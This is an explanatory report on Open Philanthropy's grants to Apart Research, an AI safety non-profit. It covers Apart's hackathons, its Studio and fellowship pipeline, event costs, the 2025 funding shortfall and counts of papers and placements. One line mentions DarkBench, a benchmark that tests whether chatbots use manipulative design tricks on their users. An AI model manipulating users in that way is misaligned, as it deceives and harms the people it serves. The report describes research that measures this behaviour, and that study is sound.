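# Open Philanthropy's grants to Apart Research and what they paid for

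## What is Apart Research, and how does it bring newcomers into safety research?

Apart Research is a small non-profit that looks for newcomers to AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction, or the pursuit of aims that nobody intended. The field is young, and many of its researchers started out in other fields, such as software engineering or physics. Apart runs hackathons, weekend events where teams carry out and submit a small AI safety project, and then helps the best teams turn their projects into academic papers. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has paid for some of the hackathons.

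Esben Kran, who co-founded Apart in 2022, is an entrepreneur who also helped start a games studio, according to Apart's short biography, *Esben Kran*. Apart ran its early hackathons under the name Alignment Jams on itch.io, a site for weekend game-making contests. The first began on 30 September 2022, though one of Apart's later tallies starts in November. Its announcement, *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon*, invited people to probe language models the way a psychologist probes a subject. It also described the weekend as a test of whether hackathons could produce real research, give participants experience and work at a larger scale. Fifteen people submitted seven projects after 44 hours, according to *Results from the language model hackathon*.

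The second event, on 11–13 November, was much bigger. *Results from the interpretability hackathon* reports 147 sign-ups and about 70 people submitting work. One of the prize-winners that weekend, the physicist Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, later became Apart's co-director. Apart told donors that Kran became board chairman and interim chief executive in 2025 while building Seldon, a for-profit sister company. By November 2025, Apart was referring to Kran as its previous chief executive.

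### Why pay for a weekend?

Open Philanthropy classified its January 2025 grant for Apart's monthly hackathons as capacity building, according to the copy of the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*. Funders use that term for spending meant to increase the number and skill of people working on a problem, rather than to pay for one piece of research.

The argument for weekend hackathons is that they let people find out whether they are good at safety research without a large commitment. A hackathon takes two days, while many full-time fellowships require a move to another city or a career break. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025), a forum post written for Apart, presents this smaller commitment as the main difference between Apart and traditional fellowships.

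By Sunday evening the organisers also have a piece of work from every team that finished, and they can use it to choose people. In a late 2024 funding application on Manifund, a website where projects post such applications and donors comment on them, Apart Research said that it disregards CVs and invites people to its fellowship on the strength of the judges' reviews. This should help people who have no contacts in the field and no famous university behind them. But a weekend favours people who work fast, and Apart Research counts it as a merit that the method picks out teams who can "iterate fast". Research that takes months also requires patience, which two days can't measure, so the later steps of the route matter a good deal.

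Hackathons can also produce a large volume of work. In March 2024 Apart ran one with METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and needed many test tasks. The 168 participants produced 230 task ideas, 108 specifications and 28 working implementations, and ten participants went on to Apart's fellowship. A funder with little interest in recruitment might still pay for the tasks.

### From sign-up to fellowship

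Anyone can enter one of Apart's hackathons. According to *Join the interpretability research hackathon*, people only had to make an account and sign up for the November 2022 event, and those who could not code were welcome. They worked alone or in teams of up to six, online or at one of five local sites, from Aarhus to Atlanta. Apart supplied starter code, project ideas and prizes of up to $1,000. An expert gave a talk on Friday evening, work started at half past seven, and written reports on the findings and their relevance to AI safety were due at two on Sunday afternoon. People could arrive late or leave early, and many evidently did, since participants at the previous event had worked an average of 17 hours.

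The format has changed little since then, but the events have grown. A hackathon in June 2026 had 17 sites across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region and drew 216 submissions. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages. According to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, a local organiser's account, Apart handled the prizes, judging and platform and covered most of the site's expenses, while an unpaid volunteer found the house, the speakers and the mentors. Of the 33 people who turned up in Bogota on Friday, 25 submitted a report.

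Newcomers do not always know what research involves. Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues (2026) report in *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* that many participants at the same event's two Mexican sites arrived expecting to build a product. A three-hour rehearsal on the first day revealed this early enough for mentors to steer the teams towards a research question.

Judges score the reports. At the first hackathon, they rated qualities such as novelty and reproducibility from one to ten, and gave double weight to how well the result informed the long-term alignment of language models, which means making them act as people intend. In November 2022, participants also rated one another's entries, but the judges, Kran and Neel Nanda, made the final choice. Nanda works on interpretability, the branch of safety research that studies what happens inside an AI model.

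Since late 2024 the next step has been the Studio, a programme of about four to six weeks. Apart invites the teams behind the top 5 to 20% of projects, according to its fellowships page, Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*. Invited teams don't fill in a separate application form. Instead, they have about two weeks to turn their weekend report into a polished blog post, according to Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*. Apart asks for clearer writing, a comparison with the most similar earlier work, more samples and some analysis of uncertainty. It warns teams against trying to improve their methods, because they are likely to take on too much. Staff comment on the draft and decide whether to admit the team. Anyone may choose to publish the post and stop there.

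Those who stay spend about four more weeks writing a formal research proposal, which can also serve as a grant application. Apart Research's participant guide, *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, describes the work as "self-driven". Participants get templates, tutorials and sessions with staff on request, and fill in a short progress form each week.

About 40% of Studio participants go on to the fellowship, which lasts three to six months. Fellows work remotely for at least ten hours a week, alongside a job or a degree, and are lead authors on any resulting work. The late-2024 application describes a four-stage process that should end in a peer-reviewed paper or something equally useful. Staff meet with each team weekly, review its deliverables at each stage and put it in touch with outside advisers. Each team also gets a research project manager, computing resources and help with conference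 travel, but no stipend by default.

Taken together, Apart's percentages suggest that between 2% and 8% of hackathon projects reach the fellowship. This is a rough estimate, because one percentage counts projects and the other counts people, and some invited teams decline. The Mexican result is within that range, since Apart selected one project out of 19. Apart keeps the numbers low deliberately. JaimeRV describes a "wide entry and a narrow exit" and calls the departure of most people after the hackathon or the Studio a feature, since they leave with some experience and a finished piece of work while the staff concentrate on the few who continue. In Apart's "partnered fellowships", another organisation sets the research agenda and provides the mentors, and some of these fellowships recruit directly, without a hackathon.

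Kran said in 2025, in a reply to a forum post titled *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, that Apart's staff spend most of their hours on the stages with the fewest participants. But Open Philanthropy's 2025 grant was for the hackathons, which reach the most people and require the least from each.

### One project's path

Alex Foote, a data scientist with a master's degree, entered the November 2022 hackathon alone and won a prize. The project was about neurons, the small units inside a language model. For each word or word fragment the model reads, a neuron produces a number called its activation, and interpretability researchers want to know what makes a given neuron respond. A common method was to collect the passages that activated the neuron most strongly and look for what they shared. This is slow, and most of the text in a long passage is irrelevant to why the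 neuron responded.

Foote automated part of it with a program that took a passage that strongly activated a neuron and removed words for as long as the activation stayed about the same, which left a short snippet. The program then used BERT, a language model that is good at filling in blanks, to swap each remaining word for likely alternatives, and measured the neuron again. This produced a set of nearly identical snippets, some of which activated the neuron and some of which did not. One neuron in Foote's report had an activation of 2.90 on a snippet of the code that marks a figure in a document. Without the full stop and bracket at the start, the activation fell to 0.04. A reader can see from a few such pairs what the neuron is sensitive to, instead of having to guess from the raw passage.

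As a judge, Nanda commented warmly, offered to talk about turning the idea into a proper tool, and pointed out a mistake. In a model of this type, a neuron's response to a word depends only on that word and the ones before it, so trimming or swapping later words could not reveal anything.

Five months later the project had become a paper, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), whose other authors include Kran and Fazl Barez, both of Apart. The new tool first discards every sentence after the word that activates the neuron most, for the reason Nanda had given. It then merges the snippets into a graph, a branching diagram of the words that activate a neuron and the words that must come before them. The graph can predict where the neuron will fire in text it was not built from, so anyone can check how good the explanation is.

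Foote and colleagues tested this on 50 random neurons from each layer of a small six-layer model. For each neuron, they built the graph from half of its 20 most activating passages and tested it on the other half. In the first layer, the graphs identified on average 85% of the words on which the neuron fired, and 74% of the firings they predicted were correct. In the last layer, the figures were 67% and 45%. The researchers attributed the drop to neurons in later layers responding to abstract ideas, which a list of exact words captures badly, and they expected the problem to be worse in larger models. The test also left out weaker activations. A follow-up, *Neuron to Graph* (2023), came out in May and aimed to cover every neuron in a model.

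In an application from around the start of 2024, Apart Research says that Foote's project became a publication at ICLR 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences. But in the same application, Apart lists its fellows' ICLR work under a workshop track. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the conference, generally with lighter review, and acceptance at one counts for less than acceptance to the main conference. It is still a good result for someone whose first attempt was a weekend's work.

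Foote's path was shorter than today's because the Studio did not yet exist, and a promising team went straight from the judges to Apart's staff. It also began before Open Philanthropy's earliest recorded support, which dates from December 2022, a month after the hackathon. Foote's case therefore illustrates how the route works, but its start can't be credited to the grants.

### Whom Apart wants to reach

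Apart says it seeks people like Foote, who already have a technical occupation. In its late-2024 application, it described its target as "senior professionals" in fields relevant to AI safety. In a 2025 reply, Kran listed "Apart is an undergraduate talent pipeline" among common misunderstandings and wrote that most hackathon participants are graduate students or further along. Kran estimated from memory, and offered to check, that about 30 to 40% are mid-career technical people, which would still make them a minority.

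Experienced professionals may be more common in the later stages. Apart Research reports that 74% of participants in its fellowship programmes are working professionals and 26% are students. But a working professional can be just a year out of university, and the median experience is 4.3 years, which is not senior.

Who takes part also depends on who organises an event and where. The Mexican sites in 2026 targeted beginners and recruited through universities. Montalvo and colleagues describe their 65 attendees as mostly students or people early in their careers, none with previous research experience in AI safety. In Bogotá, most of those who submitted a report had also never done AI safety research.

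## How much did Open Philanthropy give, when, and how much did it matter to Apart?

Open Philanthropy's known grants to Apart total $250,000 to $292,000, depending on which of its own figures is right. Its grants database has two entries for Apart, from December 2022 and January 2025, both with hackathons as the stated purpose. The grants made up a minority of Apart's income. Five months after the second award, Apart told donors that it would have to disband its team unless it found new funding.

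### Two entries and a missing $41,050

On its page for the first award, Open Philanthropy describes two grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons, but in its list of grants it gives the amount as $89,000. Most likely, the first grant was for $89,000, a second for $41,050 came later, and Open Philanthropy updated the description without changing the listed amount. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since no separate entry for $41,050 is known. If so, the second grant could date from 2023, because the entry would have kept the first grant's date.

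The December 2022 date comes from a third-party copy of the database. It is consistent with the entry's position in the funder's own list, where several nearby grants have 2022 in their titles.

The January 2025 entry is for $161,280 and covers monthly hackathons, with no stated term. Its amount and date come from Longterm Wiki's copy, not from the funder's own page. The amounts in the two entries' descriptions total $291,330, while the two listed amounts total $250,280.

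There is no known award from 2023, 2024 or 2026. Open Philanthropy may still have made grants in those years, because it applies its own principles about which grants to include in its database. Kran wrote in 2025 of "a few smaller grants over the last years", which fits three grants but could also fit four or five.

The first award was small by Open Philanthropy's standards. The same part of the list includes $625,000 for FAR AI, another AI safety non-profit, and $110,000 for one independent researcher, Jérémy Scheurer. FAR AI's grant was general support, which it could spend as it chose, but Apart's two entries mention only the hackathons, not the fellowship.

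In practice the money may have been more flexible than that. A grant for hackathons frees other income for the fellowship, even if the grant itself must be spent entirely on the events. Kran has also said that Apart received "quite a few" general support grants of $90,000 to $400,000 from all the well-known funders in the field. Open Philanthropy's awards fall in or very near that range, so Kran may have been counting them.

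Open Philanthropy filed the first award under potential risks from advanced AI and the second under capacity building. The list containing the first award also has a capacity-building category, so the funder could apparently have put Apart there from the start. Perhaps a different team handled the second application, or the funder had come to see the hackathons mainly as a way to recruit people. The descriptions are too short to show why the category changed.

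### The price of a hackathon

Open Philanthropy paid $130,050 for four hackathons, or about $32,500 each. The 2025 grant comes to about $13,400 per hackathon if it covered a year, and twice that if it covered six months.

Apart has published several of its own figures for the cost of hackathons. In a 2023 application on Manifund, it asked for $50,000 to run five. In late 2024, it put the cost of an event at $2,000 to $12,000, often with a subsidy from a partner. In its 2025 appeal, it told donors that $50,000 would pay for three hackathons, and in November 2025 it said that about $12,500 would launch one for more than 300 people.

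| Date | Who gave the figure | Cost per hackathon |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Open Philanthropy | about $32,500 |
| 2023 | Apart Research | $10,000 |
| Late 2024 | Apart Research | $2,000 to $12,000 |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | about $13,400, if the grant covered a year |
| Mid-2025 | Apart Research | about $16,700 |
| November 2025 | Apart Research | about $12,500 |

The first grant looks expensive beside the rest, though the figures probably don't all cover the same things. In the 2023 application, Apart budgeted $35,000 of the $50,000 for a project manager, $10,000 for prizes, and only $5,000 for marketing, software, travel and everything else. A $2,000 event can't include much staff time. The 2022 award may have paid for a lot of it, when Apart was less than a year old. But even if the four hackathons cost only the listed $89,000, that is $22,250 each, more than twice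 what Apart asked for per event a few months later.

The events have also grown. Apart's first 13 hackathons drew a little over 900 people, or about 70 each, and at that size the 2022 price comes to roughly $470 per participant. By mid-2025 Apart was planning for more than 200 participants a month, which would put the second grant at about $67 per participant, again assuming a one-year term. Apart was quoting donors the same price at the time ($200 for three participants). The match makes a one-year term somewhat more plausible, though it may be a coincidence.

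Apart seems to have roughly kept to the monthly schedule. It reported five hackathons between June and November 2025, although its running total rose only from 42 to 45 in that time.

These events have always had other sources of money besides Open Philanthropy. Its first award funded four hackathons, and Apart had already held 13 by the time of the 2023 application. Sponsors have since paid some of the larger costs. They provided over $20,000 in prizes for the November 2025 hackathon, which Apart expected to draw more than 1,000 people. Those prizes were worth more than Apart's usual price for an entire event.

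### Who else paid?

When Apart applied to Manifund in 2023, it named one current funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term survival. SFF's "speculation grant", a fast-tracked award made ahead of its main funding round, supported Apart's operations and part of the cost of the hackathons. Apart did not mention Open Philanthropy, so the money for the four hackathons may have run out by then.

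Three people backed the application, and their comments explain a donor's reasoning in more detail than anything Open Philanthropy has published about Apart. Renan Araujo had run a site for one of Apart's hackathons in April 2023, with about 30 participants, as part of a talent programme for Brazilian university students. Araujo said that Apart had thought up good research questions and found speakers and mentors, which would have been too much work for the local organisers. Araujo limited the donation to $5,000, a tenth of the money available, and hoped that someone with a more technical background would assess the quality of the projects. Another donor, Anton Makiievskyi, had heard good things about Kran and thought further rounds would cost little.

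Larger sums followed in 2024. Longterm Wiki records $59,000 from ACX Grants, a programme run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, and dates it to February, though it could not confirm the exact day. Late that year, Apart said it had raised over $500,000 in the previous 12 months. It named among its sources ACX Grants, the Foresight Institute, which funds research on emerging technologies, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which funds work on AI safety and other large-scale risks.

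Apart Research raised about $680,000 in the year to mid-2025 and named SFF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy as the sources. The January 2025 grant is the only known Open Philanthropy award from that year, so the total very likely includes it. If so, Open Philanthropy supplied about 24% of what Apart raised in the period. The two annual totals overlap by several months and can't be added together, which makes it hard to work out Open Philanthropy's share of funding over Apart's whole life.

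Open Philanthropy's $161,280 was about a quarter of the $680,000 Apart raised that year, which is a lot to lose, but it would not have covered Apart's costs for long. In late 2024 Apart wanted $452,000 for the four months from December to March, or $113,000 a month, nearly two thirds of it for staff. At that rate, the grant would have lasted about six weeks, and the full $680,000 about six months.

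### The 2025 shortfall

In late 2024, Apart Research said it was raising enough money to operate through 2025 and 2026. The following June, it warned that its existing funding would run out that month and launched a public appeal for $954,800, which would pay for another 12 months.

About 73% of the budget, or $691,200, was for eight full-time staff. Another $102,000 was for travel and $54,000 for direct programme costs, which Apart described as infrastructure for the fellowship and Studio, research software and conference travel. The budget had no separate line for the hackathons, though it covered the staff who ran them. The appeal does not give a reason, but Apart may have left the hackathons out because Open Philanthropy and the event sponsors were already covering their direct costs.

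This plan, at about $80,000 a month, was already more modest than the one from late 2024. Apart also set lower targets. It needed $238,700 to continue its research and events for three months and $477,400 to last until the end of the year. With only $120,000, it would have had to cut staff and all of its programmes, and would have focused on automated tools for research and recruitment.

The campaign started slowly on Manifund, where early pledges came to $346 against a minimum of $10,000. Many of these early donors were past participants, who offered between $10 and $60 and wrote about what the hackathons had done for them. The total shown for the whole campaign at its close was $619,921, about 65% of the goal. That would have paid for nearly eight months of the planned budget.

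Apart still shrank, and by November 2025 it had about four full-time staff, half the number in the appeal. Its late-2024 team included a communications specialist and an engineer who helped participants scale up their experiments. In November 2025 Apart was asking donors for about $80,000 and $100,000 to hire people for much the same work. It may have cut posts to make the money last, or staff may have left while its future was in doubt.

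Apart Research did not scale back its hackathons when its staff shrank. After the campaign, it told a donor that it was reorganising and planned a larger hackathon team and more frequent events. Apart estimates that each hackathon can take two or three times as many people for little extra money. But the fellowship needs staff time for every team, and in November Apart said that it could not support all its qualified applicants.

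### Kran's account

Kran explained publicly during the campaign that the immediate cause was a rejection by LTFF. Apart had been confident of another grant because it had exceeded the goals of its previous one, but LTFF was itself short of money. According to Kran, the person handling the application at LTFF ranked it second among all those under consideration, but LTFF turned it down because of the size of the request.

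Kran also admitted some mistakes. Apart had planned its growth assuming that its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and Kran thought in hindsight that staying at its mid-2024 size for longer might have been better. Apart had also relied too much on past results to predict what funders would do, and had spent too little time meeting them in San Francisco and London. Slow replies from funders, which Kran called normal in the field, left little time for the appeal.

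When a commenter wondered whether Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support, Kran replied that it had "not pulled any funding". Kran called its grants "pivotal" but said they were a minority of Apart's income and smaller than Apart had hoped. Kran found it hard to understand why Open Philanthropy had not supported Apart's growth, and complained that the team responsible for the grants had engaged little and that Apart had lacked the chance to answer the funder's doubts before it made its decisions. Kran was writing in public while hoping for more money from Open Philanthropy, which is a reason to discount the praise a little and take the complaints seriously.

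Open Philanthropy's grants could be pivotal to Apart even though they made up a minority of its funding. Kran said that money for specific research projects was fairly easy to get from technology companies and a range of foundations, but money for recruiting and training people across a whole organisation came mostly from Open Philanthropy, LTFF and SFF. Once LTFF had said no, there were few other funders to ask. Kran thought that an organisation like Apart would depend on larger grants from Open Philanthropy unless it could build a base of public or wealthy donors. Open Philanthropy's decision not to give more may therefore have affected Apart at least as much as the grants it did make.

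Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published its reasons for making the grants or for keeping them small. In 2024 it announced a higher bar for grants that drew on the limited time of Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of its money. It also said that Good Ventures was leaving a handful of smaller causes, worth less than 5% of its annual giving, and had no plans to leave any of its main areas. Open Philanthropy's second grant to Apart came after that announcement and was larger than the first, although the higher bar could have made a large grant less likely.

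## How many people have gone from Apart's events to papers and safety jobs?

By November 2025, Apart had counted more than 5,000 hackathon participants, 22 peer-reviewed papers and 30 placements, its word for past participants who took jobs at other organisations. Apart did all the counting itself, and most of the totals come from its fundraising appeals. In the table, the rows up to mid-2025 come from four Apart funding applications, and the November 2025 row comes from JaimeRV. The January 2026 row comes from Apart's profile on Meetup, an events site, and the last row comes from Apart's undated *About* page.

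| Date | Hackathons | Participants | Projects | Fellows | Papers | Placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 13 | 900+ | 168 | – | – | – |
| Around the start of 2024 | 19 | 1,248 | 209 | 24 | 3 | – |
| Late 2024 | 20+ | 2,100+ | 350+ | 70+ in 2024 | 13 | – |
| Mid-2025 | 42 | 3,500+ | – | 105 | 22 | 26 |
| November 2025 | 45 | 5,000+ | 485 | 105 | 22 | 30 |
| About January 2026 | 55 | 6,000+ | – | – | 22 | – |
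| Later in 2026 | 50+ | 8,700+ | 1,700+ | 100+ | 60+, perhaps not all peer-reviewed | – |

The hackathons have grown far more than the fellowship. Hackathon participation rose more than ninefold in about three years, but the total number of fellows has barely increased since mid-2025. In late 2024, Apart Research asked for money to support over 200 fellows in the following year. A year later, it had supported 105 fellows in its whole history.

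Some totals are hard to reconcile. The late-2024 application gives both 2,100 and 1,800 as the minimum number of participants. Ten new hackathons between November 2025 and January 2026 would be far more than Apart's usual one a month, so events may be counted differently on the Meetup profile.

### Who counts as a participant?

Apart's participant totals probably include many people who signed up but never submitted anything. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026), an account of judging at Apart's September 2026 hackathon, gives 971 sign-ups and 234 entries. Teams at the Bogotá site of the June hackathon averaged 2.3 people. If September's teams were the same size, about 530 people submitted work, or 55% of those who signed up.

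The same estimate for Apart's whole history gives about 3,900 authors for 1,700 projects, which is less than half of the 8,700 participants. The 3,900 would also count people twice if they entered two hackathons. Team sizes may differ elsewhere, but that can't explain the whole gap. A January 2026 hackathon on manipulation by AI had over 500 participants and 70 projects (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026, *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*). That is more than seven people per project, and Apart's rules in 2022 limited teams to six.

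The November 2025 figure of 485 projects was most likely too low. JaimeRV published it during the weekend of Apart's largest hackathon up to then, when the participants were still writing their reports. Between that figure and the latest ones, Apart added about 1,200 projects and 3,700 participants, or one project for every three people. That is a higher rate than at the September event, which had one for every four, or the January event, which had one for every seven.

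### Papers at conferences and workshops

Apart's papers are the best documented part of its record, though the totals mix main-conference papers with workshop papers, which count for less. Around the start of 2024, Apart said in an application that its fellows had published six papers in 2023. Three of these were at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and at workshops at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Apart called all three "conference papers" elsewhere in the application.

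The late-2024 application is clearer, listing 13 peer-reviewed papers divided into six at main conferences and nine workshop acceptances. Those add up to 15, perhaps because two papers appeared at a workshop first and a conference later. Apart also named six main-conference papers, five of which study what happens inside language models, such as how a model does addition or relearns a concept that researchers have removed.

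In mid-2025, Apart Research said it had two "oral" papers at ICLR 2025, a distinction the conference gives to a small share of papers. In November, JaimeRV named only one, DarkBench, which tests whether chatbots use manipulative design tricks on their users.

Apart seems not to have updated the total of 22 papers, which was the same in mid-2025, in November and in about January 2026, although its teams had continued to publish. JaimeRV lists five papers since June, one at the main NeurIPS conference and four at its workshops, which would bring the total to 27 if none was in the earlier count.

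Apart's later figure of "60+" is for "publications in AI safety", with no mention of peer review, so it may include other reports and preprints, which are posted online before review. It may also include work by the research scientists Apart now employs. The rise from 22 to 60 therefore doesn't show that newcomers are publishing nearly three times as much.

Apart's fellowship may have produced roughly six papers for every ten projects. In 2024, it had more than 70 fellows on 25 projects, or about three people on each. If that was typical, 105 fellows would have worked on about 37 projects, which can be compared with the 22 papers. The share of projects that became papers could be lower, because some papers may have come from Apart's staff and one project can produce two papers. It is still a good rate for people working part-time, even if more than half of the acceptances were at workshops,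 as in 2024.

Few hackathon projects lead to papers. The 485 submitted projects led to 22 papers, or 4.5%, and the real percentage is lower if Apart undercounted the projects. Some events have done better. A hackathon on the risks of several AI systems interacting, held with the Cooperative AI Foundation, drew over 150 sign-ups and 21 submissions, and led to two NeurIPS workshop papers.

### What thirty placements amount to

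The 30 placements Apart counts are equal to 0.6% of its 5,000 participants. Fewer than 29% of its 105 fellows have a placement on that count, because the 30 include at least one person Apart describes only as a hackathon participant, a research engineer at the Cooperative AI Foundation. Apart has not said how many of the 30 were fellows.

Neither percentage measures how a fixed group fared over time. To measure that, Apart would have to take everyone who joined in, say, 2023 and check how many had safety jobs two years later. Its participant total probably counts returning participants more than once. It also includes people who had only just joined. More than 1,000 people were taking part in a hackathon the weekend JaimeRV gave the figure of 5,000. Without them, the 30 placements would be about 0.75% of the total.

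Recent fellows have also had little time to find work. The Studio began only in December 2024, so few people who went through both it and the fellowship could have started a new job by November 2025. Others were still students or did not want to change jobs. Apart also counts research by people who stay in their own profession as a benefit.

The figure of 30 may well miss some people. In a comment on Apart Research's 2023 application, Kran said that Apart lacked the capacity to track everyone's career. Two years later, JaimeRV wrote that Apart had collected only limited data on people at local sites, and that organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had reported several more career changes. Apart was trying to improve its tracking, but the headline figures on its 2026 web page do not include placements.

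### Where did they go?

Apart said in 2025 that its placements were spread over more than 20 organisations, so most employers can have taken only one or two people. Several are AI safety organisations, including METR, FAR AI and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between people and AI systems. One participant founded another safety organisation, Geodesic Research, which studies whether the reasoning that AI models write out can help keep them safe.

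Other destinations are harder to classify. The University of Oxford is not a safety organisation, but the two fellows whom Apart described as "on track" for posts there in early 2024 were to work with safety researchers. Anthropic develops and sells AI models and has safety teams, so a job there may not be in safety. One former fellow leads safety research at Martian, a commercial AI company, and another founded Asymmetric Security, a security company.

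At least two employers named in Apart's late-2024 application are not safety organisations. Lionheart Ventures is an investment firm, and Apart listed a position there among the career benefits participants reported. Prolific recruits participants for online studies. Apart identified a fellow at the time as a staff researcher at Prolific, but did not say that the fellow got the job through Apart.

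Participants have also gone on to other training programmes, including MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors; LASR Labs in London, where participants write a paper together; and a fellowship run by CHERI, a Swiss group concerned with risks to humanity's survival. A place on one of these is a sign of progress, but it is temporary and may lead to nothing further. Apart has also hired people from its own events, which helps the field but is weaker evidence that other employers value the training.

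### The METR hackathon, six months on

About six months after the hackathon it ran with METR on 22–24 March 2024, Apart reported on the same small group of participants, which is closer to a proper follow-up than any of the overall totals.

According to the announcement *Join the AI Evaluation Tasks Bounty Hackathon*, METR would pay people who created the test tasks it needed three times what a professional would earn for doing the task, plus bonuses. A task that would take a software engineer ten hours could earn its creator $4,500.

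Participants came up with 230 task ideas, and about one in eight became a task METR could run. Apart did not say how many of those METR bought. JaimeRV later said the event created "hundreds of Tasks for METR", which is true only if ideas count as tasks.

All ten participants who became Apart fellows had contributed to the 28 working versions. They were 6% of the 168 who took part, about twice the 3% rate across all Apart's hackathons, based on its mid-2025 totals. The payments may have attracted more skilled people than usual, and the event was closely tied to the needs of one employer.

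After six months, the ten fellows were finishing five research projects. NeurIPS workshops had accepted papers from two of them, one on testing whether AI models can find flaws in cryptographic protocols and one critiquing Meta's cybersecurity tests for its models. The other three projects were still in progress. Six fellows were moving from careers in technology and cybersecurity into AI safety, and the other four were still studying.

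Those six are 3.6% of the participants, compared with an overall placement rate of 0.6%. But Apart describes them as "transitioning", which could mean anything from applying for jobs to starting one. Apart has since said that one participant in the hackathon, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics, joined METR's technical staff.

### Thirty-three people in Bogotá

The Bogotá site of the June 2026 hackathon lost participants both before and during the weekend. Gelves (2026), the main organiser, reports in *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* that 179 people applied for roughly 40 places. Gelves accepted about 60, expecting that some would not come. On Friday 33 arrived, and 25 of them submitted reports, covering 11 projects.

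Some of the losses had local causes. Sunday was a national election day, and one of the strongest applicants had to work at the polls. Participants also had trouble finding teammates on Friday because Gelves had not published a list of who was coming. The internet connection was poor, and teams paid for their own computing.

Of the 13 participants who answered a survey beforehand, two had published AI safety work and nine had at most taken a course or read about the subject. But Gelves had asked applicants what problem they wanted to work on and how they would start, and had given priority to people who had already engaged with AI safety.

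That selection may explain part of the Bogotá site's success. Two of its projects won prizes and two more received honourable mentions, out of 13 such awards across the hackathon. The prizes were divided by region, with three set aside for Latin America, but Bogotá's projects also scored well with the judges. Six of its 11 projects were in the top fifth of all 216 submissions. The other 16 sites had 24 of their 118 projects in the top fifth, almost exactly what chance would give.

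The site cost about $3,430, or $104 per attendee and about $310 per finished report. Apart paid roughly $3,030, and AI Safety Colombia, the local group, paid the rest. Food was the largest expense at $1,594, and the rented house cost $528 for three nights. The total leaves out Apart's central costs and six weeks of unpaid organising by Gelves, who had a full-time job.

When Gelves wrote about the event in July, Apart had not yet decided which of the Bogotá teams would continue in its programmes.

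## How much of this was due to Apart, and at what cost?

Apart probably helped some people into AI safety research sooner than they would have got there alone, but nobody has compared its participants with similar people who did not take part. That comparison would show Apart's counterfactual effect, meaning what would not have happened without it. For job placements, Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, asks whether the person would have got the job anyway and whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. If either is true, the programme has moved people around without adding to the field.

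Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programmes, including Apart. None had published a comparison group or followed up its rejected applicants, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

Without a comparison group, the next best evidence would be employers' accounts of whom else they could have hired. Participants' estimates of what a programme changed are weaker, and satisfaction scores are very weak evidence about careers. Almost all of Apart's evidence is of these last two kinds.

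### Survey scores

In its 2023 application, Apart Research reported that taking part in a hackathon raised people's estimates of their own chance of an AI safety career by 9.15%. Its application from around the start of 2024 gave the same number in percentage points, which is a much larger claim. Someone who started at 20% would end at about 29% on the later wording, but just under 22% on the earlier one. Apart probably meant percentage points. It apparently had not updated the figure, even though it had held six more hackathons between the two applications.

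Taken literally, a rise of 9.15 points would mean about 114 extra people in AI safety careers from the 1,248 who had taken part by then. Nearly two years later, Apart counted 30 placements from about four times as many participants. Some of that gap may close as students graduate, and Apart's count misses some people. But survey respondents may have been keener than other participants, or may have become less keen within a month.

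By late 2024, Apart Research was using a different measure. Participants rated the hackathons' effect on their decision to pursue an AI safety career at 5.7 out of 10. When asked about recommending the events, they gave an average of 8.9, so they seem to have enjoyed the hackathons much more than they were influenced by them.

Apart also reported a net promoter score of 64, which is high on a scale from −100 to 100. The score is the percentage of people who give a 9 or 10 when asked if they would recommend something, minus the percentage who give 6 or less. Apart's two earlier applications used the same name for an average rating out of 10, which was 8.7 in one and 8.6 in the other. The comparable figure in late 2024 is the average rating of 8.9, a small improvement.

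None of the three applications gives a sample size, response rate or survey date for these figures. In a comment on the forum post *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the hackathons' organisers offered to share privately what participants thought about AI safety before and after the first two events. Asking people beforehand is better than relying on their memory, but only about 85 people submitted work at those two events. It is unclear whether the 9.15 figure comes from those events.

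### Four careers

The stories of individual participants are more informative, although Apart selected them. JaimeRV links to a fuller list of what the post calls the "best case studies".

Sami Jawhar joined METR's technical staff, which JaimeRV attributes largely to an Apart hackathon project. Apart had earlier made the same claim about an unnamed entrepreneur, almost certainly Jawhar. The claim is plausible because METR co-hosted the hackathon and could see the work directly. But both statements are in Apart's words, with no quotation from Jawhar or METR. METR also supplied the problem and the payments, and might have found Jawhar through its own open call.

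Philip Quirke, while still an Apart fellow, said that any future job in AI safety would be "because of Apart Lab's help". FAR AI then hired Quirke as a project manager, and Quirke later became a research lead at Martian. On Apart's home page, *From Idea to Impact*, Quirke credits Apart with helping in the move from IT, with "zero AI experience", to that position in less than two years. This is fairly persuasive, since little in Quirke's earlier career pointed towards safety research. But FAR AI and whoever provided the $90,000 in grants that Quirke also won can share the credit for the job at Martian.

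Luke Marks, now a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that Apart's fellowship provided "1.5–2 years of counterfactual career progress". This suggests that Marks would have expected to reach the same point without Apart, but later. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, one of the 17 programmes in the audit. If Marks is on it, the post may be temporary, and Anthropic will share the credit for Marks's later work.

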